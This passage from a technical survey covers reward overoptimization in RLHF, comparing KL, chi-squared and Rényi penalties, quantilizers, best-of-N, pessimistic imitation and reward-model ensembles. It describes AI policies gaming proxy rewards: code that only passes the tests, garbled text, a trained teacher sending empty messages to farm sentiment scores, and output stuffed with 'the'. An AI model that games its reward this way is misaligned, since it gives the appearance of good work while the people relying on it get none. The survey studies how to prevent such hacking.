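Some newer methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize. It used GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of gold reward, and the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results accurately. A simple quadratic in d had a similar error, so the evidence for the curve's exact shape is weaker than the evidence that performance rises and then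 falls.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more data. One now comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The part that involves K follows from a general inequality. For any function f of the answer,

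$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{f}].$$

Suppose true reward is normally distributed under the base policy, with standard deviation σ. Setting f to t times the reward's distance from its mean gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. The value of t that minimises this bound gives σ√(2K). When K is 3 nats, the gain is therefore at most 2.45 standard deviations, and doubling that limit requires 12 nats.

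The data impose a similar limit, because M comparisons can identify good answers only among the answers they include. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. A larger budget lets the policy optimise for differences that the data cannot resolve, while a smaller one leaves some of the information in the data unused.

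They tested the prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variance in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M and 57.1 percent for M. When the labels were noisy, ln M fit slightly better than its square root. The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the KL-optimal policy, not actual reinforcement learning. As in 2022, a model supplied the true reward, so the formula covers errors from limited or noisy data but not errors from raters who all make the same mistake.

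*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller KL penalties with more reward hacking. This fits the early-stopping account, since a weaker penalty lets the policy move farther from its starting point. But other researchers doubt that distance is the right thing to control. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without making the proxy more accurate. Some developers of reasoning models omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), for example, leaves it out because such models are expected to move far from where they started.

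In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward flatter regions of the proxy reward. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change in the answer would lose most of the score. In their experiments, this method did better than a KL penalty, both with a learned reward model and on mathematics problems that another language model graded. They do not show that it avoids regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. Test-only code may well lie in such a region, since many variants of it pass the same tests.

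### What equal limits allow

The three restraints covered so far can be compared by how likely each would let a rare event become. A KL penalty and a KL limit are closely related, because the best policy under a given penalty is also the best policy within some limit.

A quantilizer with q = 0.05 makes no answer more than 20 times as likely as under the base policy. Its KL divergence from the base policy is therefore at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is at most 19. A KL limit of 3 nats and a chi-squared limit of 19 are comparable in the sense that the quantilizer just fits within both.

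Suppose an event has probability p under the base policy and x under the new one. Merging all answers into two groups, those where the event happens and those where it does not, can only lower the KL divergence. A limit of b nats therefore requires

$$b \;\ge\; x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} \;\ge\; x\ln\frac1p - \ln 2.$$

The second step drops a positive term and uses the fact that x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is never below −ln 2. Rearranging gives

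$$x \le \frac{b+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

For garbled text, p is 0.0001 and the bound is 3.69/9.21, or 0.40. It is nearly exact, since a policy can reach 0.399 within 3 nats. For the chi-squared divergence, the same merging gives

$$x \le p + \sqrt{19\,p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.044. The quantilizer's bound is p/q, or 0.002.

| Limit | Best average proxy score, in standard deviations | Test-only code (p = 0.0499) | Garbled text (p = 0.0001) | Event with p of one in a billion |
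| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence of 3 nats | 2.45 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 19 | 2.17 | 99.9% | 4.4% | 0.014% |
| No answer more than 20 times as likely | 2.06 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.000002% |

The second column assumes that proxy scores are normally distributed under the base policy. On that assumption, the KL limit allows a score less than half a standard deviation higher than the quantilizer's cap does. But it also allows garbled text to become 200 times as common.

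The KL bound falls so slowly because it depends on the logarithm of p. Making an event ten thousand times rarer in the base policy lowers the quantilizer's bound by the same factor, but may lower the KL bound by less than half. Evidence that the base policy almost never does something disastrous therefore gives much less assurance under a KL limit than with a quantilizer. These figures are worst cases, in which the policy uses all of its allowed KL divergence to make one event more likely. It does this only if the proxy gives the event a high reward, which is more likely when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

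Developers also usually measure KL divergence as an average over prompts. An assistant that always writes garbled text diverges from the base policy by 9.21 nats, so it could write garbled text on 32 percent of its prompts, behave exactly like the base policy on the rest, and stay within an average of 3 nats.

All three limits let the assistant write test-only code almost every time. If an exploit has a base probability of one in twenty, a twentyfold increase is enough to make the assistant use it every time.

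### Chi-squared preference optimization

Chi-squared divergence has a direct connection to reward errors. Let e be the size of the reward model's error on an answer, and let ε² be the average of e² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,e\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^{2}\right]\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi,\pi_0)}.$$

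So a reward model that is accurate on the base policy's answers stays reasonably accurate for any policy within a small chi-squared divergence. KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. In the coding assistant example, garbled text contributes only 0.0009 to the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's answers. But a policy within 3 nats of the base policy can write garbled text 40 percent of the time, which adds 1.2 to the reward model's average error. Under a chi-squared limit of 19, garbled text can add at most about 0.13.

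The inequality holds for both systematic and statistical errors, provided ε measures the distance from the true reward. For the coding assistant, ε² is 0.053, and 94 percent of it comes from test-only code. Because this familiar exploit is already present in the base policy, ε is 0.23 before training begins, and the bound is weak.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built a training method on this connection. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model. DPO starts from the KL-optimal policy and solves for the reward, which gives

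$$r(a)-r(b) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}.$$

The constant Z cancels. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts the human choices well, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

Chi-squared preference optimization replaces the ln z in DPO's implied reward with z + ln z, where z is the ratio π/π₀. If one answer's probability stays the same and another becomes 100 times as likely, their implied rewards differ by 4.6β under DPO and by 103.6β under the new formula. It therefore takes far stronger evidence to make the policy amplify an answer that much. The added z comes from a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy. The method also clips extreme differences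 in implied reward.

If rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy under this combined penalty makes any answer at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under a KL penalty alone, that factor can reach about e^(R/β). For R = 3 and β = 0.2, the two limits are about 16 and 3.3 million.

The guarantee resembles the one for pessimistic offline learning. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's loss relative to any other policy π is at most a constant times

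$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2(\pi,\pi_0)}{n}}.$$

As in offline learning, poor coverage of other policies does not weaken the bound. The bound's constant can be large, since it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a problem in which DPO's loss shrinks only as 1/ln n with n comparisons, whatever the value of β. Going from 100 comparisons to a million would cut DPO's loss by a factor of three and the chi-squared method's by a factor of 100. DPO overfits to reward errors when β is small and stays too close to the base policy when β is large.

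The proof assumes that people's choices follow the true reward apart from random noise. It also needs a β that depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and the authors do not know how to choose that value from data.

They tried both methods on summarizing online posts and measured how often the summaries won a comparison.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
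| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row shows the usual DPO setting, where the difference is within the margin of error. The advantage appears when someone trains for too long or sets β too low. This advantage is still valuable because a developer who can't measure the true reward may not notice either mistake.

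### Best-of-N with a chi-squared penalty

The same penalty can work without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first prove a bound for ordinary best-of-N. Apart from constants and logarithms, its loss relative to a policy π is at most

$$\frac{R\,\big(1+\chi^2(\pi,\pi_0)\big)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from reward errors. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, so it can raise the mean squared error by at most a factor of N. N therefore controls both how widely the method searches and how much it limits the effect of reward errors. Even with the best N, the guaranteed loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), although a loss proportional to ε is possible.

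Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to separate settings. It works in three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, choosing λ so that the weights average one.
3. Go through the answers in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

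The result approximates the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which these authors define with an extra factor of one half. For the coding assistant, β = 0.2 therefore gives the same policy as α = 0.1 in the conservative Q-learning example. Here λ is 0.47. The procedure accepts an ordinary fix 5 percent of the time, a careful fix 13 percent of the time and test-only code 21 percent of the time, and it always accepts garbled text. Garbled text is so rare that it still makes up 0.13 percent of the final answers, compared with 13 percent for test-only code.

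More sampling does not change these figures, whereas best-of-N with 8,192 draws would return garbled text 56 percent of the time and test-only code nearly all the rest of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best possible dependence on ε and that its guarantee holds however large N becomes. The number of draws it needs grows in proportion to R/β, but would grow as e^(R/β) if the same accept-or-reject procedure were used to imitate the KL-optimal policy.

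They compared the two methods on school mathematics, competition mathematics and exam questions, using several language models and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N at 8,192 draws lowered the Phi-3-Mini model's school mathematics accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base policy, while the chi-squared version raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the chi-squared version raised it by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared version, because they reported its best β but did not tune N.

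*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) partly reverses the verdict. Block helped develop the chi-squared version, but the paper notes that well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed it in practice. Its explanation is that the earlier theory measured expected reward, while developers often measure win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or a strong model prefer the new answer. Win rate depends only on the ranking of the answers, and best-of-N uses only that ranking. The chi-squared version also depends on the size of the scores, and Sriraman and Block prove that its win rate can fall far short.

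Best-of-N still overoptimizes under this measure when N is too large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the right amount of selection. Sriraman and Block instead change the penalty, counting only the part of each answer's probability under the policy that exceeds M times its base probability, for some chosen M. A policy with no such excess obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/M, so the penalty is in effect a soft version of that cap. They prove that this penalty keeps the optimal win rate and that performance does not decline as N grows.

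How much this matters depends on whether win rate is the right goal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* argues that win rate can be an insufficient measure and that expected reward is preferable. Under win rate, a slightly clumsy fix and a fix that deletes the user's files each count as one lost comparison.

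## Reward errors that a small KL divergence lets through

Under a limit of 3 nats, the coding assistant could write garbled text 40 percent of the time. Even a much tighter limit can fail, for two reasons. If reward errors are extreme enough, a policy can earn any proxy reward with almost no divergence from the base policy. And if the base policy only imitates people the designers trust, a policy can stay close to the base policy while doing things those people would never do.

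### Heavy-tailed rewards

The tail of a distribution is the probability of values above a high threshold t. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so extreme values are rare but not negligibly rare. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy reaches any chosen average reward at any chosen KL divergence above zero. To build one, pick a threshold t and scale up all the outcomes above it until their total probability is c/t. Then scale down everything else to make room. Each outcome above t is worth more than t, so together they contribute more than c to the average. If their original probability was p and their new one is x = c/t, the divergence is

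$$x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², and let c = 10. With t = 10,000, the new policy raises the probability of a reward above t from one in 100 million to one in a thousand. This adds about 20 to the average reward, which is more than c because rewards above t average 2t. The KL divergence is 0.0105 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats.

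The same construction gets no cheaper when the tail is light.

| Tail of the proxy reward | Cost at t = 10,000 | Cost at t = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/t² | 0.0105 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 9.99 nats | 10.0 nats |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 50,000 nats | 5 million nats |

The KL divergence is roughly x times ln(1/p). As t grows, x shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while ln(1/p) grows like the logarithm of t for the power-law tail, like t for the exponential tail and like t² for the normal tail. On the two lighter tails, other policies can raise the average by the same amount with a smaller divergence, but raising it by 10 still takes at least 7.6 nats with the exponential tail and 50 with the normal one.

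A stronger KL penalty does not solve the problem, because for any β a policy can gain arbitrarily large reward with a penalty close to zero. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum. A quantilizer's expected reward is limited here because, with q = 0.05, it samples from the top 5 percent of outcomes, whose reward averages 8.9 under the 1/t² distribution.

If the true reward is light-tailed, almost none of the extra reward can be true reward. If it is normally distributed under the base policy, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise its average by at most 0.017 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the outcome where proxy reward grows without limit while the policy is no more useful than the base policy. "Catastrophic" overstates the harm the theorem implies, because the same limit applies to losses of true reward. Such a policy could do much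 worse than the base policy only if rare disasters gave the true reward a heavy negative tail.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is likely to find them when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. In their toy model, a system can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the average reward even if they are no more frequent. Once that average is large, letting quality slip loses little proxy reward and frees some of the allowed KL divergence.

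### Light tails help only if errors are independent

Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result for a proxy reward V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the true reward of the KL-optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence matters because of the form of the optimal policy, which multiplies each base probability by

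$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

When X is independent of V, the second factor does not change the distribution of V. The true reward improves as much as it would have if the developers had trained on V with the same β, and the errors only add to the divergence.

The coding assistant shows why this assumption matters. Its proxy rewards never exceed 3, so they have no heavy tail. But the large errors, 1.0 for test-only code and 3.0 for garbled text, occur on the two responses whose true reward is zero, and no value of β makes training worthwhile. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and true reward caused the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, because the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed.

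Errors that average zero at every level of quality are not enough either. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad items, but has noise with a standard deviation of 2 for items between −1 and 1. A score of 10 then almost always belongs to a middling item with lucky noise, because an item whose true quality is 10 is far rarer. As the required score rises, the average quality of the items that pass levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but high scores favour the upper edge of the noisy range.)

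Selecting the best of many samples can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with independent quality and error, and in most cases quality had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal errors, the true value of the winner rose steadily up to N = 65,536. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked somewhere between about N = 100 and N = 1,000, then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection barely raised the true value at any N. So best-of-N's cap on amplification limits the damage from heavy tails but doesn't guarantee improvement.

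### Tests on real reward models

Whether this affects current systems depends on their reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic base policy.

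Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, and its log-probability under the Llama model was around −1,340. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base policy by a large amount, 13.35 nats, and raise its average reward by only a little, less than 0.03.

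These tests are reassuring about the two models but not conclusive. A light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one reader expected both error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed, and argued that almost nothing about the outcome is predictable if the two are not independent.

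Kwa and colleagues planted a heavy-tailed exploit in a reward to see whether ordinary training would find it. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and created a proxy reward by adding an error that grew very fast with the number of times the word "the" appeared. The training program automatically adjusted its KL penalty to steer the KL divergence toward a target. The language model first wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the", then text made up mostly of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

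Clipping the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this, but it discards information when the stakes themselves are heavy-tailed. A trading system with clipped profits, for example, would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Divergences that charge more for rare events

Another remedy is to replace KL divergence with a measure that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family with an adjustable order α:

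$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergences D_α include the three restraints from earlier sections. D_α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which the policy amplifies any answer's probability, which a quantilizer caps. Under a limit on D_α, the best policy gives zero probability to answers with rewards below a threshold λ. It multiplies the base probability of each answer with a reward r above λ by a weight proportional to (r − λ)^{1/(α−1)}. These weights increase linearly with reward at α = 2 and approach a quantilizer's equal weights as α grows.

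The paper proves that, for any α above 1, a fixed limit on D_α keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a large class of heavy tails. This class consists of tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. The bound grows as the divergence to the power 1/θ, so it is weaker for heavier tails, which have smaller θ. It also does not fall to zero when the divergence does. The result therefore rules out unlimited growth in the proxy reward, but does not show that the true reward improves.

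This theorem does not cover tails as heavy as 1/t². In the earlier construction, the chi-squared divergence stays near 100 no matter how high the threshold is. Because the variance of the reward is infinite, a policy can gain without limit by spreading its extra probability over many thresholds. The quantilizer's cap still works because it requires only a finite average.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the team made the tail heavier by raising each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off.

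In a second test, the heavy tail came from weaknesses in the reward model. The policy's tokens went directly into the reward model, so nonsense strings could earn very high scores. An independent model's scores again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but plateaued under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. Both tests used β = 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same β is a stronger penalty at higher orders, and some of the added stability may come from policies simply staying closer to the reference policy.

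### Why a careful imitator leaves room for exploits

The second failure can occur without extreme rewards. Cross-entropy training, the usual way to train an imitator, keeps the KL divergence of the trusted people from the imitation small. But KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy close to the imitation can still be far from the people, as in the earlier example of a harmful action with a probability of 0.005. Cohen and colleagues show that a very good imitator should be expected to leave room for such policies, and that this room is unusually useful to a reward-maximizing agent.

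The imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrations. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^−n, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

Take any program that predicts the people well, and change it as follows. Until some event E happens, it behaves as before. After E, it runs a search for actions that earn a high proxy reward. If the change adds Δ bits, the new program starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. As long as E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data can separate them. Applying the change to every program shows that, right after E, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's belief is on people suddenly maximizing the proxy reward. So for any sequence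 of actions a from then on,

$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta \ln 2,$$

where ξ is the imitator and π\* is the reward-maximizing policy. If the change takes 30 bits, the agent can switch to maximizing reward for at most 21 nats. It pays this once, however long it goes on acting afterwards.

The bound depends on how simple the event and the reward function are, and on a further term that is small when the agent's target has a short description, but not on how safe the demonstrators were or how many demonstrations they gave. More data helps only because simple events are no longer unprecedented once they have occurred, and the simple ones run out extremely slowly. For example, the thousandth, millionth and billionth steps are all unprecedented when they arrive, and all are easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that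 the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Until such an event occurs, an agent can copy the imitator exactly and use none of its KL budget.

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, and the theorem matters most if policies with nearly maximal proxy reward are both harmful and simple to describe. But it means we can't assume that better imitation of safe people would eventually make the KL limit safe.

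Cohen and colleagues see an advantage in KL divergence over total variation distance, which counts only the total amount of probability moved. Under a limit on total variation distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy reward, even if the base policy perfectly copies the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions to which the base policy gives zero probability.

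Training the imitator to minimize its own divergence from the person instead would close part of the gap. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies learners trained this way to match a teacher. Their divergence is infinite if they ever do something the teacher never does. Even with this training, a policy can have a small divergence from the imitator and a large one from the person. If an action has a probability of 0.0001 under the imitator and 10^−100 under the person, the imitator's divergence from the person is only 0.02 nats. But a policy that takes the action 40 percent of the time can be about 3 nats from the imitator and 91 nats from the person.

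### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The Mixtral base model wrote the student's lines, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each transcript ended after 256 tokens.

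A constant KL penalty per token was hard to tune because it became too small to matter once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, while a larger penalty kept the teacher from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It even switched from double to single spacing to fit more in. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch or for ensuring that the student stayed silent, but the teacher used nearly all of it trying, with moderate success.

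GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better.

| Comparison | Judged better |
| --- | --- |
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% |

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something that happens in one of about 22,000 (e^10) conversations into something that happens in every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher diverged more from real conversations than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts.

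The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple, and the base model did not readily rule it out. But the theorem relies on behavior being simple because it maximizes reward, and that was not why silence was simple. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had not learned to earn much reward.

### Total and per-token budgets

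Most of the teacher's KL divergence from the base model came from the first few turns. After several empty turns, the base model also assigns a high probability to another one, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL. The average KL per token can therefore be small in a long conversation, even if the initial switch to the pattern adds a lot. A switch that adds 10 nats averages 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000.

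Cohen and colleagues checked this by doubling the length of the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, whereas the teacher should have behaved more normally if the average per token were what mattered. They advise developers to think about the total. For an agent that works for days, the theorem implies a single budget for its whole operation, because the agent can save the budget and use it all at once.

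### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator itself pessimistic. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

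Suppose two equally plausible models describe how a programmer responds to a bug.

| | Careful fix | Ordinary fix | Harmful action | Ask for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.45 | 0.545 | 0.005 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |

Averaging the models gives the harmful action a probability of 0.005, which a reward-maximizing agent could amplify. The pessimistic imitator rules the action out because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the programmer taking it.

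The guarantee follows in one step. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy π therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator}),$$

and a policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

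The set has to be large enough to keep the true model. It includes each model whose current weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. To guarantee that the risk of losing it is below 1 percent, α has to be less than a hundredth of w, and the designers can only estimate w.

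A small α also means more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have a finite expected total, so requests become rare. Their limit on that total is

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where |A| is the number of actions. This can be absurdly large. In their toy example, an imitator learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million models of the human agent and α = 10^−14. If the models start with equal weights, the limit is around 10^50. In 20 simulated runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, about 4 percent of the steps that needed a recommendation, and no client left. The proof is far more cautious than the behaviour, at least when the true model is on the list.

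For human demonstrators, nobody can be sure that it is. The ideal version is also intractable, because it requires weighing every program that might describe a person. Cohen and colleagues could not test it because they knew of no state-of-the-art language model trained on this principle. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also keeps the agent near human behaviour, which limits how far it can surpass its demonstrators, and it permits any exploit that the demonstrators use.

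### Pessimism about how the world works

The idea of taking the worst case over plausible models came from an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which applies it to models of the world instead of models of a person. Its agent ranks possible world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent takes models from the top of the ranking until they cover a share β of its belief (a different β from the KL penalty's), then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It lets a human mentor choose the action when the mentor seems likely to earn clearly more than this worst-case value, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

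The safety proof uses almost the same construction as the attack on the Bayesian imitator. For any event E that has never happened, consider a world-model that matches the true world until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. This model fits past data as well as the truth does. If β is close enough to 1, it stays on the agent's list, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Averaging over models gives an untested possibility a little weight, which an optimizer can exploit, but when the agent takes the worst case over models, the same possibility is enough to rule out the action.

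The designers do not have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as checking for it is no harder than the computations the agent's world-models can do. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where w_E is the starting weight of the model in which E ends all reward. If w_E is 2^−30, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires 1 − β to be about 10^−11. An agent that covers 95 percent of its belief gets no useful guarantee against such an event.

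An agent with pessimism this strong can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance, measured by observed reward, eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its requests for help become rare. In their example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

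The drawback is that the agent treats every new event, even a helpful one, as a possible disaster, and some new events are unavoidable. For example, the millionth step will arrive whatever the agent does, and if the agent's list includes a model in which all reward stops at that step, it has to call the mentor. Like the pessimistic imitator, the design is intractable except with very simple models. Its guarantee would cover an agent's first attempt to tamper with its own reward, if nobody had done so before, but not the second.

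## Lowering the reward where the reward model is unsure

A KL penalty treats two equally rare answers alike, even if the reward model's score is well founded for one and very unreliable for the other. A developer can instead adjust the reward directly, subtracting more from scores based on little evidence. This is difficult because an ordinary reward model outputs only a score, with no indication of how reliable it is.

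### Reward model ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task with some random variation, such as different samples of the data. The members tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the data constrain them all, and can disagree on unfamiliar ones. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used this disagreement to counter reward hacking. They trained several reward models and combined their scores by taking the average, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the average.

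Suppose four reward models score the coding assistant's responses, and λ is one half.

| Response | Four scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fix | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Careful fix | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Test-only code | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
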